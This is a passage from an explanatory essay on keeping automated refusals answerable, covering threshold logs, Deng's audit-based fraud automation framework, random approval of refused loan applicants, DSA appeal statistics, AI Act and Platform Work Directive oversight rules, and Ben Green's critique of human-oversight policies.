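A person may also be responsible for one part of an outcome and not another. Dutch reviewers could decide whether a claim contained an error, and they cleared many of the claims the model had flagged. They had much less say over what an error would cost a family, because the tax authorities applied the law strictly until the end of 2019. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for ignoring a parent's explanation, but the officials who adopted the €3,000 rule are responsible for that rule.

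Meta is a different case because it made the decisions and could reverse them, so responsibility stayed within the company. The gap was between the appeals process users could reach and the employees who could recognise a mistake.

The test fails when two checks would each have refused the same person. Suppose a lender's software rejects an applicant with a 12% risk of default because the threshold is 10%, and a separate rule rejects anyone who has moved house in the past year, which this applicant has. The team that set the threshold can truthfully say that raising it wouldn't have helped, and the team that wrote the rule can say the same about removing the rule, so the test would clear both teams. In such cases, it is better to ask whether each check would have been enough by itself to refuse the applicant. Here both would have been, so both teams have to explain the refusal.

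## What keeps a refusal answerable?

To find out whether a check was enough by itself to refuse someone, an organization needs a record of what the check did at the time. No such records were kept at the Dutch tax authorities or for the research filter described earlier. Better records would help, but they wouldn't show whether a refusal was right. To learn that, an organization has to audit its decisions, accept some cases it would otherwise refuse, or hear appeals. European law requires some of these measures.

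### A threshold with an owner

The easiest measure is to keep a log of who set each threshold and why. Suppose the lender in the earlier example lowers its threshold from 15% to 10% on 3 March. The log records the date, both numbers, the manager who approved the change and the manager's reasons. The reasons should include what each error costs, so that anyone can check the threshold against the cost rule. If the manager writes that a missed case costs three times as much as a false refusal, the rule gives a threshold of 25%, so the stated costs don't justify 10%.

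The lender also keeps a record of each refusal, with:

- the score and the version of the model that produced it;
- the threshold in force that day;
- every knock-out rule the applicant matched;
- the name of any reviewer, and what that person could see.

Suppose an applicant with a 12% risk complains about a refusal on 10 March. The employee handling the complaint can see that the lender would have approved the same application in February and that no other rule would have blocked it. The new threshold caused the refusal, and the employee can use the log to find the manager who can reconsider it.

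The log also needs an entry for every new model, including one that a vendor installs.

Storing this information costs little, but writing down the reasons carries a legal risk. Meta's internal documents on scam ads reached journalists, and managers elsewhere may conclude it is safer to write less. Publishing exact thresholds would also help fraudsters stay just below them. A company therefore has good reason to let only complaints staff, auditors and regulators see the record, as long as the complaints staff can actually use it.

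The named owner of a threshold can become a scapegoat. If the owner needs the sales team's consent to change the threshold, and the log names only the owner, the sales team can escape blame for blocking a change. The owner needs the authority to change the threshold, and the log should also name anyone who blocked a change.

### Evidence before automation

Deng's fraud framework lets software act alone only where recent audits of a random share of cases support it. In the period described earlier, it allowed automatic approval for scores up to 0.0373, based on 6,643 audited payments, of which 85, or about 1.3%, were fraudulent. A sample can understate the true rate by chance, and testing many thresholds makes such errors more likely, so the framework adds a safety margin. This raised the estimate to 1.906%, still below the 2% limit. Of the 2,777 payments approved in that period, 41, or about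 1.5%, turned out to be fraudulent.

Strict limits need far more evidence. If the audits find no errors at all, the smallest sample that supports automation is:

n = log δ / log(1 − α)

Here α is the error limit and δ is the accepted chance of wrongly declaring the software safe. For a single test with δ at 5%, a limit of 2% requires 149 audits without an error, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

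Deng proves that a company can't use past audits and current scores to guarantee today's error rate unless it assumes something about how that rate changes. The proof compares two possible worlds with the same payments, scores and audit results so far. In one, every payment the software approves today is honest, and in the other, every one is fraudulent. Because the company can't distinguish the two, it makes the same decision in both, and no guarantee based on that data can hold in the second.

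The framework therefore makes the company state how fast the error rate could rise, before anyone looks at the audit results. It permits automation only if:

estimate with safety margin + (maximum rise per day × average age of the audits) ≤ error limit

The audits in the example were 15.21 days old on average, and the estimate was 0.094 percentage points below the limit. Fraud could therefore have risen by about 0.006 points a day since then without exceeding the limit. A manager who thought fraud could rise faster would have to choose a lower approval threshold or none.

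Deng tested the framework on three sets of historical data, first assuming no change over time:

| Data | Share automated | Share needing human review |
|---|---|---|
| E-commerce payments | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| European card payments | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some of the automated cases. More audits add to analysts' work, but they can also provide the evidence needed to automate more cases. In one set of e-commerce runs, auditing 5% of payments left analysts with 27.0% of the total to review, auditing 10% left them with 23.2%, and auditing 30% left them with 37.6%.

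The results depend heavily on how fast the error rate is assumed to change. When it could rise by 2.5% of the limit each period, the automated shares fell to 5.4%, 5.4% and 59.5%. For the e-commerce data, that meant a rise of 0.05 percentage points a day. At 10% of the limit, the software could automate nothing in any of the three cases. But in a separate test on synthetic bank account applications, it still automated 99.2%, so no single figure can serve as a general warning threshold.

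A company that assumes too little change can get a false guarantee. In simulations where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, the framework approved unsafe automation up to 99.96% of the time when it assumed no change, and at most about 4% of the time with the correct assumption. Overstating the change by half almost eliminated these false approvals, but it also cut the chance of approving safe automation from 29.5% to 1.2%.

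The audits supported automatic blocking only for Bitcoin transactions, where about 0.5% of those blocked were legitimate. They never supported it in either set of payment data. A shop that adopted Deng's limits could hold suspicious orders for an analyst. A card issuer with ten seconds to answer couldn't wait for one, so it would have to accept weaker evidence for its refusals or approve more of the risky payments.

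Deng simulated the audits, and the data contained no decisions by real analysts. The tests therefore show how much automation the statistics would permit, but they don't show whether a bank's staff would find the right answers or keep up with the work.

### Approving some refusals at random

An analyst can audit a blocked payment by asking the customer whether it was genuine. To audit its loan refusals, a lender has to approve a random sample of the applications it would otherwise refuse, as Monedo did.

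Suppose the lender in the earlier example has a 30% risk threshold and randomly approves 5% of applicants above it. Of every 1,000 applicants, 100 have a 40% risk, so the lender approves five of them. With the amounts estimated earlier for Monedo, a repaid loan earns $65 and a default loses $155, so each of these loans loses $23 on average. The lender needs roughly 400 of these loans to estimate the share of refused applicants who would repay to within about 5 percentage points. They would cost about $9,000, which may be affordable, but finding 400 borrowers would take 80,000 applications. A small lender could wait years, and by then its model may have changed.

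The lender can learn faster by sampling more applicants close to the threshold, where a small change in policy would affect the decision. It might approve, at random, 20% of applicants just above the threshold and 1% of the riskiest. It must record each person's chance of approval and later weight each borrower by the inverse of that chance, so that someone who had a 20% chance counts as five people.

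Riskier applicants make the evidence more expensive. With the same amounts, Monedo's random sample would have lost about $158,000.

The borrowers can lose too. In the 5% example, two of every five people chosen would default on a loan made to collect data, and they could end up with debt collectors and a worse credit record. The lender could make these loans small, waive late fees and keep defaults off credit records, although easier terms might change who repays. Rules on affordable lending may forbid some of the loans.

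Random approval also treats equal applicants differently, since one applicant scored at 40% gets a loan and another doesn't. But the one who misses out would have been refused without random approval too, and later applicants gain if the lender finds that it has been too strict. The case for random approval is much weaker if the lender never acts on the results.

Platforms can usually avoid this problem. A reviewer can judge most removed posts by looking at them, so a platform can check a random sample without putting harmful posts back online.

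### What appeals reveal

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, relies on users to find many of the mistakes in moderation decisions. Under Article 17, a service that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, usually has to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule or law behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to contest the decision.

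Article 20 of the DSA gives users of all but the smallest platforms at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which software can't make alone. Software can remove a post by itself, and the DSA guarantees human involvement only if the user complains. Rejecting the complaint automatically, as in the Al-Shifa case, would seem to break Article 20 if the user was in the EU.

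In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that the largest services reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, though the rates varied widely.

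| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure how often the original decisions were wrong, because people with good reason to appeal are more likely to do so. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If 30% of the wrongly treated users appeal and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 75 appeals. A perfect review would reverse 30 of them, or 40%, although only 10% of the removals were mistakes. The other 70 mistakes would stand because nobody appealed them.

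A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. YouTube's could mean that it makes few mistakes, reviews complaints harshly or receives many baseless ones. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints, and YouTube imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for this reason in those six months. Having people make the initial decisions doesn't guarantee many or few reversals either. Apple leaves decisions about App Store ads to people, and it reversed 8 of 370 appeals over accounts (Rijo, 2026, *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*).

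Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. In the second half of 2025, users submitted 14,989 disputes, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them, according to Maynard.

In the year to March 2026, one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. If other bodies rule for the user when a platform fails to provide the post, that would help explain the higher overall figure. A platform can lose this way even if its decision was right. Few users get this far, but the centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

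An appeal also depends on the quality of the original explanation. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's regulator, reports that it received more than 2,000 complaints about possible DSA breaches in 2025, mostly about inadequate reasons for platforms' decisions or about systems for reporting illegal content. The complaint systems have faults as well. KPMG compared the audits the DSA requires and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, with complaint handling among the main problems.

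Regulators can now check platforms' figures more easily because, since early 2026, platforms have had to report their decisions in the same categories they use in the EU's public database of statements of reasons. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that this makes mismatches between the reports and the database easier to find. Even a perfect match would show only that a platform counted consistently.

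### A person who can override the software

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what software recommends. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each refusal.

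Lenders don't have to meet these requirements yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the date they start to apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model without Article 14 applying, which gives it a reason to put off improving the model.

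The high-risk credit category excludes fraud detection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies the exclusion even when the fraud model's output feeds into the credit assessment, provided that the model's main purpose is to detect fraud. Suppose a lender uses one model to estimate the risk of default and another to detect forged payslips. If the second model flags a genuine payslip as forged and the lender refuses the loan, the oversight rule may not cover the model that caused the refusal.

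The draft guidelines also treat several systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A lender that combined the two models in a single product might therefore lose the exclusion. The final version needs to be clearer on this point. Either way, the GDPR can still apply to an automatic refusal by a fraud system.

The Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, those who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and platforms must evaluate at least every two years how automated decisions affect workers. Workers can also ask for a human review, although Fisher Phillips, another law firm, notes an exception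 for those who count as business users.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law (Parekh and Bell, *EU Platform Work Directive*). In a country that missed the deadline, a worker generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform and has to wait for the national law.

| EU law | Where a person comes in | What software may still do alone |
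|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | After the user complains | Remove the post |
| AI Act | Must be able to override or stop the system | Refuse, unless another law forbids it |
| Platform Work Directive | Before the platform suspends or closes an account | Score the worker and recommend closure |

A human decision can still be quick. If a delivery platform's software recommends 300 suspensions a day and one employee has eight hours to review them, each case gets 96 seconds. The platform could meet the wording of the directive while the software still determined almost every result.

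### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They often fail to notice the software's mistakes, and their overrides can make decisions worse. Green argues that the policies can also do harm by making it easier to adopt flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person has the final word. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

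Green would require an agency, before adopting a tool, to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency's case for the tool would then have to be open to public review and receive approval through a democratic process.

The evidence on reviewers supports much of this, but not all. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm, while the hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low. Oversight can also mean watching the whole system instead of reviewing individual cases. An employee who sees refusals jump by 60% overnight and switches off a faulty model may protect more people than a large team of reviewers, and Article 14 covers that power too.

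The Commission's draft guidelines partly address Green's concern that human oversight excuses bad tools. A company can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding human oversight, because the classification depends on what the system is for. But human involvement can help the company show that the system does only preparatory work, which may exempt the system if it doesn't profile people. Green's concern applies more to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

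Another way to keep a refusal answerable is to test the human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects such tests to range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist would confirm that a fraud analyst has a button to release a blocked payment. An experiment could plant 50 payments known to be legitimate among the analyst's blocked cases and count how many the analyst releases. If the analyst releases only five, the button offers honest customers little protection.

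Such a test would supply some of the evidence Green wants, but usually only after the company had chosen the tool. It would need enough planted cases to be informative, and analysts who suspected a test might take more care than usual. The main disagreement is over what should follow a bad result. A regulator might accept more training, while Green's approach would keep an agency from using the tool until the agency had shown that the oversight worked.

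Green's public approval process is designed for governments and is hard to imagine for every bank's fraud threshold. Green's demand for evidence is easier to extend beyond government, and it also applies to Deng's framework. That framework requires evidence that software performs well before it can act alone, but sends every other case to an analyst without testing whether the analyst does any better.
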